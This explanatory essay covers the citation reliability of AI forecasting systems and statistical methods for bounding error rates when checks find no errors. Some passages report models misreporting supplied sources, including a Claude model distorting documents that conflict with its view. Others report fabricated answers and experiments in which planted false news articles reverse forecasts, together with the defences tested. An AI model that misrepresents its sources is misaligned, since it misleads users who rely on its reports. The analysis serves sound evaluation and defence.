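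Part of the explanation may be that models write a sentence and choose its citation by separate processes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of a model with retrieval. They found that the decision to attach a citation could be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model could therefore write a sentence from memory and attach a link that only looks suitable.

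Better search would not fix all of this, because models also misreport documents they are given. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six systems papers related to a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper closely matched the question. The sample is small, and the interval around this 68% runs from 38% to 100%. A forecasting system that similarly exaggerated how closely past cases resemble the present one would calculate its base rate from the wrong cases. Self-checking helped, since the systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones.

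A model may also misreport a source that conflicts with its own view. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a Claude Sonnet model gave unfaithful reports of about one in three such documents. When the model reasoned step by step, only 10.3% of its responses to such documents were faithful, and it was often unfaithful because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. This tendency could protect a forecast from an absurd source, but it could also make the model distort a source that is surprising but correct.

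### More sources, more inventions

Giving a model more to read can make it invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on artificial documents. A program created a database of facts and then generated the documents from it, so the right answers were known. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the documents, or details that a document left out, so any specific answer to them was made up.

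The table shows how often some of the models invented an answer, at the settings that produced the fewest invented answers. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models process. 32,000 tokens are roughly 24,000 English words.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
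| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Roig ran 26 of the models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 19 of them invented more with the longer text. The other seven were mostly weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which became less accurate overall. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented more than they had at 32,000, and none had a fabrication rate below 10%.

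Models that were good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, had found the same pattern in an earlier set of models. The test documents are artificial, and the best forecasters use other models, which may invent answers much less often. The direction of the effect is still a warning for systems that collect hundreds of pages. If each of the 212 sources for the forecast about colds contributed 500 words, the total would be about 140,000 tokens, although subagents can divide the reading.

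Onweller and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how much two of their models could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the cited pages were on topic at every limit. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. But longer research may also lead a model to write more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

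Reading more of each page seems to have a different effect from reading more pages. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the share of a small model's cited claims that were supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw more of the retrieved text. A system with a limited budget may do better to read a few good pages thoroughly than to skim many.

### When the source is false

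All these errors arise when a model writes its rationale from a source. Zhang and Stadie tested what happens when the source itself is false. They gave forecasting systems a fabricated news article along with genuine search results, on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The systems used recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

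Putting the false article in the prompt reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. A forecast counts as reversed if, for example, it changes from a rise to a fall or its probability crosses 50%. Running the same forecast again reversed 17% of the opposing share-price forecasts, so some reversals would have happened without the article. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions about shares, while the false article changed 64%.

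Systems that searched once gave the false event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts. Between 4% and 6% of rationales, depending on the system, questioned whether the event had happened. As in the Eternis experiment with a misleading article, the rationales mostly disclosed what had influenced the forecasts. A reader could have seen from the rationale which claim led to the forecast, but would have had no reason to doubt that claim.

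The models could not reliably tell the false articles from genuine news either. When Zhang and Stadie showed them each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. The events were more recent than the models' training data, so invented and real events looked equally unfamiliar.

The rebuilt AIA and Grok systems offered only partial protection. With the article in their search results, AIA reversed 54% of opposing share-price forecasts and Grok reversed 60%, compared with 80% for systems that searched once. But AIA and Grok search more widely, and on a subset of 60 questions they found the article on their own in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a single search. The AIA supervisor's reasons mentioned weak sourcing in 29% of runs, but it can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident,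 and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

The false article barely changed average accuracy. Share-price forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without it and 52% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article implied the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to imply the right one. Average accuracy alone would not have shown how strongly the article affected the forecasts.

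These results are for short horizons. In a further test on share prices, the article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts but 54% of 30-day ones. It might have less effect on a forecast about 2040, because one week's news should matter little over that period, but Zhang and Stadie did not test horizons that long.

Lu and Zhang ran a similar experiment with small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from ForecastBench. One false article moved 56% of the forecasts it opposed to the other side of 50%, and five false articles moved between 69% and 73%. Five balanced articles on the same topic also moved between 17% and 32%, so part of the effect came from reading more about the subject. With five false articles, the Brier score of the best of the three forecasters rose from 0.184 to 0.372, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

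An article's stated publisher also made little difference to these models, with an average shift of about 0.21 whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. Genuine news also misled them when it pointed to the wrong outcome. Lu and Zhang suggest that the models treated anything on the topic as strong evidence.

### Grounded claims and true claims

A grounded claim matches its source, but it may still be false. A sentence that accurately summarised a fabricated report and linked to it would pass every citation test described above.

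A checker therefore needs to give two verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a model judge first whether the original citation supports a claim, and then whether all the available evidence does. The model is instructed not to use other sources to make up for a bad citation. If a figure is correct but its link is wrong, the claim fails the first test and passes the second, and the fix is to change the link. An accurate summary of a false article passes the first test, and the second can catch the error only if somebody finds better evidence.

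Readers may more easily mistake relevant pages for supporting ones when a system supplies many links. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that retrieval can reduce hallucination and still increase misplaced confidence, because documents lend authority to conclusions they don't justify. Their perspective article doesn't measure this effect, but the warning is consistent with the gap that Onweller and colleagues found between relevant and supporting pages.

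### What retrieval improves

The best argument for retrieval is that it supplies facts from after a model's training cutoff. Before their experiment, Zhang and Stadie asked their models about 20 dated events from 2026 without giving them search results. Every model answered "unknown" to all 20.

Retrieval has also improved accuracy. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) says that the 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues, which combined retrieval with several forecasts, approached the accuracy of competitive human crowds. *AIA Forecaster* reports that letting agents choose their own searches gave far better results than the fixed searches of earlier systems, but was not enough on its own to match superforecasters.

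*The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting* (Zhang, Abbood and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieving structured statistics significantly improved forecasts, while retrieving news headlines made them worse. A simple system that retrieved once also outperformed one that alternated between searching and reasoning, using a tenth of the tokens.

Retrieving news made the probabilities from Lu and Zhang's small models worse, although the models became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. For one model, the Brier score rose from 0.159 without retrieval to 0.250 with it. Its average probability rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. News coverage tends to concern things that might change, and a weak model may treat the coverage itself as evidence that they will. Telling the model to use base rates and keep fewer articles lowered the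 score to 0.184, which was still worse than without retrieval.

### AuditForecast: a starting probability and separate updates

Ordinary systems read the evidence, discuss it in prose and then state a number. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, propose a system called AuditForecast that records how each piece of evidence changes the probability. It works in three stages:

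1. The model looks for a suitable quantitative method, such as a standard model of how share prices vary. It then searches for the figures that the method needs and calculates a base probability, p₀.
2. It looks for relevant facts that the base probability leaves out. It drops any that the calculation already includes, and merges or drops those that share a cause.
3. It gives each remaining fact a multiplier, and a program combines them.

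The multipliers apply to odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The multiplier for a piece of evidence Eᵢ is an estimate of

LRᵢ = P(Eᵢ | yes) / P(Eᵢ | no)

that is, how much likelier the evidence would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. The final odds and probability are

o = p₀/(1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

p = o/(1 + o)

Suppose the base probability that a share will close above some price is 20%, so the odds are 0.25. A report of strong sales gets a multiplier of 2, and a new tariff gets a multiplier of 0.75. The final odds are 0.25 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.375, which gives a probability of about 27%. If the sales report turns out to be false, a reader can remove its multiplier and get odds of 0.1875, or a probability of about 16%. With an ordinary rationale, the reader would have to run the forecast again to learn how much the report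 had changed it.

If the model counted two articles about the same sales figures as separate evidence in this calculation, the odds would be 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.75, and the probability would rise to 43%. Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions that resolved in April and May 2026 (831 for the two GPT models and 709 for Gemini). They compared it with an ordinary search agent using the same model, and with the market price when the forecast was made. Kalshi, like Polymarket, is a prediction market. These are Brier scores, so lower is better:

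| Model and market | Ordinary search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

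AuditForecast did better than the ordinary agent in every row. It also beat the market on Polymarket with all three models, but on Kalshi only with GPT-5.4. On a third set of questions, FutureX, it improved greatly on the ordinary agent with GPT-5.4 (0.127 to 0.092) but negligibly with GPT-5.4-mini (0.122 to 0.121).

The method seems to help most where a good calculation is available. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the score fell from 0.160 to 0.126 for cryptocurrencies, but only from 0.254 to 0.252 for sports.

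AuditForecast was cheaper and more accurate than three deep-research agents on 142 questions. In a smaller test of 37 events, choosing the calculation before searching took an average of 11.7 searches per question, compared with 23.9 when the model searched first, and gave a slightly better base probability. Removing the independence check worsened the final score from 0.076 to 0.082, but a difference that small on 37 events could be due to chance.

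The updates are explicit, so Cao and colleagues could examine each one after the outcomes were known. A model compared the updates for share-price questions with what had happened, and rated 73% as having the right direction and 66% as having a suitable size. The forecaster overstated a fact's importance much more often than it understated it. It also left out things it had read. For share-price questions that resolved on one day in April, only about half the forecasts included news of a ceasefire with Iran as a factor, although the news had driven much of that day's rise in share prices.

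None of this tests whether the evidence is true. The second stage checks whether a fact is new to the calculation and separate from the others, so a convincing false article could pass both checks and receive a large multiplier. The model might also choose multipliers that lead to the number it would have given without them. Many questions, including the one about colds, have no standard calculation to start from.

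### The price of better evidence

Since the small models did not take publishers into account, a program should rank or exclude sources before the model reads them. Lu and Zhang found that restricting the search to the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive left the Brier score almost unchanged on ordinary news (0.248, compared with 0.250). They recommend relying on sources with verified origins, such as signed news feeds, because a publisher's name in an archive proves little. But a short list works less well for unusual subjects. A list of large news publishers would probably leave out Intercept's own website, which is the best source for Intercept's timetable.

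Checking a claim against a second source can be very effective if the two sources are independent. If two outlets each report 5% of false events as real, and their errors are unrelated, both will report only 0.25% of them. If the second outlet copies the first, the figure is still 5%. A forecaster therefore has to trace reports to their origin, which takes more searches and sometimes isn't possible. Ignoring genuine news that only one outlet has reported so far would make its forecasts out of date, so it may be better to update on such news, but by less than if it were corroborated.

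Zhang and Stadie tested two automatic safeguards against false news. In the first, a model removes any passage it considers fabricated. This cut reversals caused by a single false article from 74% to 23%, but removed 34% of the genuine passages. When there was no false news, it changed 27% of decisions, while simply repeating the forecast changed 18%. The second safeguard divides the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each and takes the median. It cut reversals from 82% to 14%, but weakened the response to genuine news by about a third. Using both takes 48 model calls, compared with one for a simple forecaster. Neither gives complete protection, and a system that searches the open web cannot divide up its sources in this way.

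Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that systems display the exact passages they used, with dates, separate evidence from inference, and report conflicts between sources instead of reconciling them without saying so. Larger models can mostly quote the passages they use. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test on clinical questions, most of the models reliably attached word-for-word quotations to their claims, but three small ones failed to do so for more than 40% of claims.

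A quotation saves the reader from searching a long page for the relevant sentence, and a program can easily confirm that the words appear there. The reader still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. At two minutes each, checking 25 premises would take 50 minutes, which is a lot for a forecast made in five. The most important premises also need a second source, because an accurately quoted article can still be false.

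## What does it show if a check finds no errors?

Suppose a reader spends those 50 minutes checking all 25 premises against good sources and finds no errors. The result is as reliable for those 25 premises as the checking was. A clean check of 25 premises is only weak evidence that the system's other forecasts can be trusted, though people usually conclude that they can.

### The rule of three

Let p be the system's error rate, the chance that any one of its claims is false. If errors are independent of one another and the checker catches all of them, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that gets one claim in 20 wrong would pass a check of 20 claims 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so finding no errors in 20 claims does not rule out an error rate of 5%.

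To find the rates it does rule out, look for the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were above that bound, a check would find no errors less than 5% of the time.

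| Claims checked, no errors found | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, made the rule well known. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls that article a seminal discussion and describes the same problem in reliability engineering, where zero failures are common. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They limit it to samples of more than 30, so the exact figure is better for a short rationale.

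Finding no errors, even in a very large number of claims, does not show that the error rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of error-free trials needed to support a tolerance ε as log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up. A tolerance of 1% therefore requires 299 claims without an error, and a tolerance of 0.1% requires 2,995. The paper also gives about a 0.7% chance that an event with a probability of 0.5% never occurs in 1,000 trials.

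The bound applies to whatever unit the checker counted. In the comments on *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, a blog post that explains the rule with typos in a book, a reader asks how 200 clean sentences can give the same 1.5% as 200 clean pages. The first figure is per sentence and the second is per page. Similarly, if a checker splits a rationale into twice as many atomic claims and still finds no errors, the bound per claim halves. The bound on the expected number of errors in the whole rationale stays about the same, because there are twice as many claims.

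### Small error rates in long reports

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but errors accumulate. If errors are independent, the chance that a report with N claims contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ:

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Someone who wants to be 95% sure that a 50-claim report contains no errors needs a system with an error rate of about 0.1%. To show that a system's error rate is that low, they would need to check around 3,000 claims and find no errors. At two minutes per claim, this would take 100 hours. At the $1.16 per claim that Huang and colleagues paid for their most careful checks with GPT-4.1, it would cost about $3,500.

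Few readers need a report without any errors. If the forecast depends on five premises and the other 45 claims are background, a 1% error rate gives a 5% chance that at least one premise is false. That risk is not negligible, but it is more useful to know than the 39% chance that at least one of the 50 claims is false.

### Errors that the checker misses

Checker sensitivity, s, is the share of real errors that a checking procedure catches. If the checker misses some, it finds an error in a claim with probability ps instead of p. The equation becomes (1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound rises to

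p ≈ 3/(ns)

A checker that catches half of all errors must find none in 600 claims to support the same 1% upper bound on the error rate that a perfect checker supports by finding none in 300.

We can measure s by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, did this with legal citations. As in a forecast, a legal citation may point to a real source that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Verma took citations from about 2,000 in court opinions and 750 in legal briefs, and corrupted them in several ways. The easiest errors to detect came from replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document. The hardest came from keeping the right case and changing only the page number, so that the cited page was about the same dispute but usually didn't support the sentence. Each model was given the passage and the cited text, and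 had to decide whether the citation was on point.

These are some of the results for court opinions. The last column gives the bound from 300 clean claims if all the real errors are as hard to detect as a wrong page:

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged | Bound from 300 clean claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
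| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.7% |

Verma found that the models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. When told to check whether the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong-page errors in court opinions, but also raised more false alarms. Their real sensitivity may be a little higher than the table shows, because a few of the "errors" they accepted may have been acceptable citations. Legal analysts who labelled a sample of citations from court opinions agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time.

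False alarms matter even when the final result is clean. A checker that wrongly flags 13% of valid claims would pass a set of 20 valid claims without a flag only 6% of the time. "No errors found" therefore often means that the checker raised several flags and a person dismissed them. That person can also dismiss a real error, so a test of sensitivity should cover the whole procedure, including the human decision.

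Other studies with planted errors report similar or lower rates:

- In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for scientific papers found 60.0% of 90 inserted mistakes. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worse on mistakes in the text (55.9%).
- *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that one system, Reviewer3, caught 10.0% of planted errors in reasoning and 35.4% of errors about experiments. Part of the reason may be that some of the systems in the study list only the 5 to 10 most important problems in each paper.
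- In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts from published studies and asked a model to check it. By my count, it caught 2 of 61 wrong entries. It also gave page numbers as the origin of two passages that were not in the studies at all.

Given the last result, finding no errors in 300 claims would only put an upper bound of about 30% on the error rate. That result comes from one model and one prompt in 2025, so it is a poor guide to current checkers, but it shows that a confident verdict of "correct" with a page number can be almost no evidence that a claim is right. A related study, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), tested models on 56 English financial documents in which people had marked 198 errors. Most of the models found fewer than half.

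Some checkers are designed to have low sensitivity. Bhaskara and colleagues, for example, told one to pass claims when in doubt. This is reasonable for a program that grades thousands of answers, since false alarms would distort the comparison, but it would make finding no errors in a single forecast much less reassuring.

Human checkers also miss many errors. Huang and colleagues gave specialists a set of hidden claims, about four-fifths of which were false. The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly, so they caught between 51% of the errors (if they judged all the true claims correctly) and 76% (if they judged none of them correctly). If checkers with this detection rate found no errors in 300 claims, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.3% to 2%.

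What a human reader means by "no errors" can also be unclear. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) found that, within each of two groups, raters agreed hardly more than by chance on whether a model's reasoning was faithful to the evidence (a Fleiss κ of at most 0.018, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). κ can be low despite high agreement when most items deserve the same answer. In the legal study, it fell to −0.07 on one set of citations even though all three analysts agreed on 80% of them. Still, two of Shin's raters, who worked in both Korean and English, also shifted their own ratings by 0.8 to 1.4 points between the languages. People probably agree more when the question is narrow, such as whether a given page supports a given sentence.

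### Errors that occur together

Errors in a forecast are often connected. If an agent misreads a table, every claim it takes from that table may be wrong, and if it confuses two trials, it may get the date, size and result all wrong. We therefore learn less about the system from checking thirty claims in one report than from checking one claim in each of thirty reports.

Statisticians who run surveys allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. They divide the sample size by it. For 10 reports of 30 claims with a correlation of 0.2, the calculation is

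300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300/6.8 ≈ 44

So the 300 claims provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to nearly 7%. With a correlation of 0.05, the bound would be 2.4%. If each report were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the sample would amount to 10 independent observations, and the bound would be 26%.

The design effect is an approximation, because different patterns of error can produce the same correlation. Suppose that a quarter of the claims are false in 26% of the system's reports, and that the other reports have no errors. The correlation is then 0.2 and the overall error rate is 6.5%, yet ten randomly chosen reports would all be clean about 5% of the time. If the error rate varied more smoothly between reports, the bound on the error rate could be closer to 3%. Both the pattern and the correlation have to be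 estimated from earlier checks that did find errors, because a clean sample has no errors to compare.

When errors cluster in a few reports, more of the reports are entirely correct than if the same number of errors were spread evenly. The reader then has to recognise the bad reports, and finding no errors in the good ones does not help with that.

### Which claims reached the checker

The rule of three also assumes that the sample is representative of all the claims. Checkers are often tempted to start with claims that are easy to look up, such as the size of Intercept's fund, and leave out claims such as "the evidence is mixed". Suppose that 70% of a system's claims are easy to look up, and that a check of 300 of these finds no errors. The error rate among the easy claims is then below about 1%. But the check doesn't rule out that the other 30% are all false, so the upper bound for all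 claims is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 31%. The true rate is surely lower, but that judgement comes from general knowledge about the system, not from the check.

Claims without a verdict cause a similar problem. If a checker confirms 15 of 20 claims and finds no evidence either way on the other five, it can accurately report finding no errors, but only the 15 count towards n. The bound on the error rate for claims like those 15 is 18%, and the five unresolved claims may well include more errors than the rest.

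Developers can also produce a clean result without meaning to. If a developer finds errors in 300 claims, changes the prompt and reruns the same questions until the errors disappear, the final sample will be clean even if the system still makes errors on other questions. The changes may have improved the system, but the developer needs new questions to measure by how much. Checking a new batch after each failure has the same effect. A system with a 5% error rate has a 36% chance of making no errors in a batch of 20 claims, and an 89% chance of producing at least one clean batch in five. If the developer publishes only that batch, readers will see an upper bound of 14% on the error rate and can't tell that it is invalid.

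The result is even weaker evidence about forecasts that look further ahead than the ones checked. A forecast for next month relies mostly on recent news and official figures, while a forecast for 2040 needs base rates covering decades, roadmaps and claims that something does not exist. Models may get these wrong more or less often. One error rate can't be calculated from the other, so the sample has to include long-range forecasts to support a conclusion about them.

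An informal reading gives no bound on the error rate. Astral Codex Ten does not report a check of the individual claims in the forecast about colds. Thousands of people may have read the four points without noticing a mistake, but most were not looking for one, and the share of errors they would notice is unknown. As the sensitivity s approaches zero, 3/(ns) grows without limit. For 20 claims, the bound exceeds 100% once sensitivity falls below about 14%.

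### Using what is already known

A bound shows which error rates would make a clean result surprising, but readers often want to know how likely different error rates are after the check. Calculating that requires Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of one error rate against another before the check by the ratio of the chances of a clean result under each.

Suppose the system's error rate is either 5% or 0.5%. The chance of 20 clean claims is 0.95²⁰ = 36% in one case and 0.995²⁰ = 90% in the other, so the result favours the lower rate by

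(0.995/0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.5 to 1

A reader who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of the lower one at about 72%. If the checker misses half the errors, it would find them in only 2.5% or 0.25% of claims. The result then favours the lower rate by only 1.6 to 1, which puts its chance at 61%. Finding no errors in a hundred claims would favour the lower rate by about 100 to 1, or by about 10 to 1 if the checker misses half the errors.

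Suppose a reader starts by treating all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If a check of n claims then finds no errors, there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is close to the 3/n given by the rule of three. For 20 claims, the exact limit is 13.3%. The expected error rate is 1/(n + 2), or 4.5% for 20 claims. However, the starting assumption is odd, because it gives the system an even chance of getting more than half its claims wrong.

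In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) criticize the usual methods by showing that different "noninformative" starting assumptions, all meant to represent ignorance, give very different answers when no events have occurred. With 20 observations, the 95% point can range from almost zero to 13.3%. They conclude that analysts should state what they really know.

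Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before an X-ray. The old agent causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients has reacted to the new one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead start out 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, with an average estimate of 0.15%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their average estimate falls to 0.022%, and they are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. A doctor who relied on the 1.8% might keep using the more dangerous agent.

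They also argue that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. The observed rate was zero, and taking that as the true rate made her illness certain. The probability was 1.8% using the upper bound of 3/13,000 and 5.3% using their best estimate of 1/14,000, so the cautious bound understated the danger by about two-thirds. In an earlier article on the case, *The First Positive*, the three calculated that assuming a single false positive in 13,000 would lower the probability from 100% to 4.9%.

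The same thing can happen when someone checks a forecast. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and has wrongly flagged none of 300 true claims. It now flags a premise from a system that gets 0.5% of its claims wrong. If the false-alarm rate is set at 1%, the rule-of-three upper bound, the premise has only a 29% chance of being false, and a reader might ignore the flag. If earlier experience with similar checkers suggests a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the chance is 67%. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

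These arguments are convincing for decisions, but they depend on good prior knowledge. The old contrast agent was a reasonable guide to the new one, but an older language model may be a worse guide to its successor. Onweller and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 supported its citations much less often than Opus 4.5. A company that sells forecasts also has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. It therefore seems best to publish the number of claims, the checker's sensitivity and the bound, and to state any prior separately so that readers can replace it with their own.

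Suppose earlier checks found 2 errors in 50 claims from the same system, and a reader gives those claims the same weight as new ones. If a check of 20 more claims finds no errors, the expected error rate is about 2.9% and the 95% upper limit is 6.7%, about half the 14% limit from the 20 claims alone. The lower limit depends on the earlier 50 claims, so it is only justified if the system has not changed much.

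### When a clean check is strong evidence

Finding no errors in a small sample of claims can rule out a very high error rate. Atmakuru and Goyal found false facts in at least 27% of the sentences in small models' reasoning. If a system got 27% of its claims wrong, a checker would find no errors in a sample of 20 claims about once in 540 attempts, or once in 18 if the checker missed half the errors.

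Clean checks are also informative about the claims they cover. If a checker examines every premise in a rationale, there is no need to generalise from a sample, and the only remaining errors are the ones it missed. For a claim that has passed, the chance of an error is

p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

assuming no false alarms. With an error rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, this is about 1%. Before the check, a rationale with 25 independent premises had a 72% chance of containing at least one error, and after a clean result the chance is 23%. With a sensitivity of 95% it would be 6%. So a donor deciding whether to rely on the forecast about colds would learn far more from a careful check of that forecast's own premises than from a clean sample of the system's other work.

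Finding no errors is strong evidence about the system in general if the checked claims are a large, random sample from many reports and someone has measured how often the checker catches similar errors.

### Planting errors

To measure sensitivity, a tester can alter some claims known to be true and mix the altered claims with the real ones. The checkers must not know which claims are tests. Huang and colleagues altered real sentences from research reports to introduce realistic errors, including faulty inferences from evidence. They revealed the tests to the specialists afterwards so that the specialists could confirm the answers, in case a planted "error" was actually true.

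If a checker catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, and the bound from 300 clean claims rises from 1% to 1.25%. But 50 is a small sample, so the true sensitivity could be lower. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that reuse their benchmarks, gives the formula for an exact lower limit on a success rate, the Clopper–Pearson limit. For k successes in m trials at 95% confidence, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(k, m − k + 1) distribution. For 40 of 50, the limit is 68%, which raises the bound to about 1.5%. Either of the two 95% limits could fail, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Using 97.5% limits for both guarantees 95% and gives a bound of about 1.8%.

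The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the legal study, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught almost all the wrong cases and 60% of the wrong pages. Its sensitivity would be about 80% in a test with equal numbers of each, but close to 60% on real errors if most of them are subtle, like the wrong pages. For a forecast, it makes sense to plant errors that keep the right source but change its meaning, such as "no significant reduction" turned into "no effect", and to report the results separately for each kind of error.

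Nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to estimate the total probability of failure modes that a test has not yet revealed. One standard estimate, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. If three kinds of error each appear exactly once in 300 claims, the chance that the next claim has an error of a new kind is roughly 1%. For a sample with no errors the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, so testers need an upper bound here too. The paper tests such bounds on 4,961 recorded sessions whose failures are already classified, so each bound can be compared with the true probability.

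### Using two checkers

With two independent checkers, a tester can estimate the number of errors that both missed without planting any. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The first caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that it catches 80% of all errors. If its 12 errors are 80% of the total, there are 15 in all. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

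The two checkers found 14 different errors between them, so about one remains. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking, releasing and recapturing animals.

If neither checker finds anything, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester first has to measure both checkers' sensitivity on material that contains errors. In the example, the sensitivities are 80% and 67%, so together the checkers should catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 93% of errors. If both then passed 300 claims, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.1%.

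The method underestimates the number of errors if both checkers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 100 errors include 50 obvious ones that both checkers always catch and 50 subtle ones that each catches 40% of the time. Each checker finds 70 errors, and 58 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 84, so the tester would expect two or three errors beyond the 82 already found, when 18 actually remain. Two language models that both accept a page because it is on the right topic could easily produce this result.

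It may be better to pair a person with a model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers, which is a good reason to use both. But if people and models look for different kinds of problem, the small overlap between their findings will make the formula give a high estimate of the remaining errors when there may be few.

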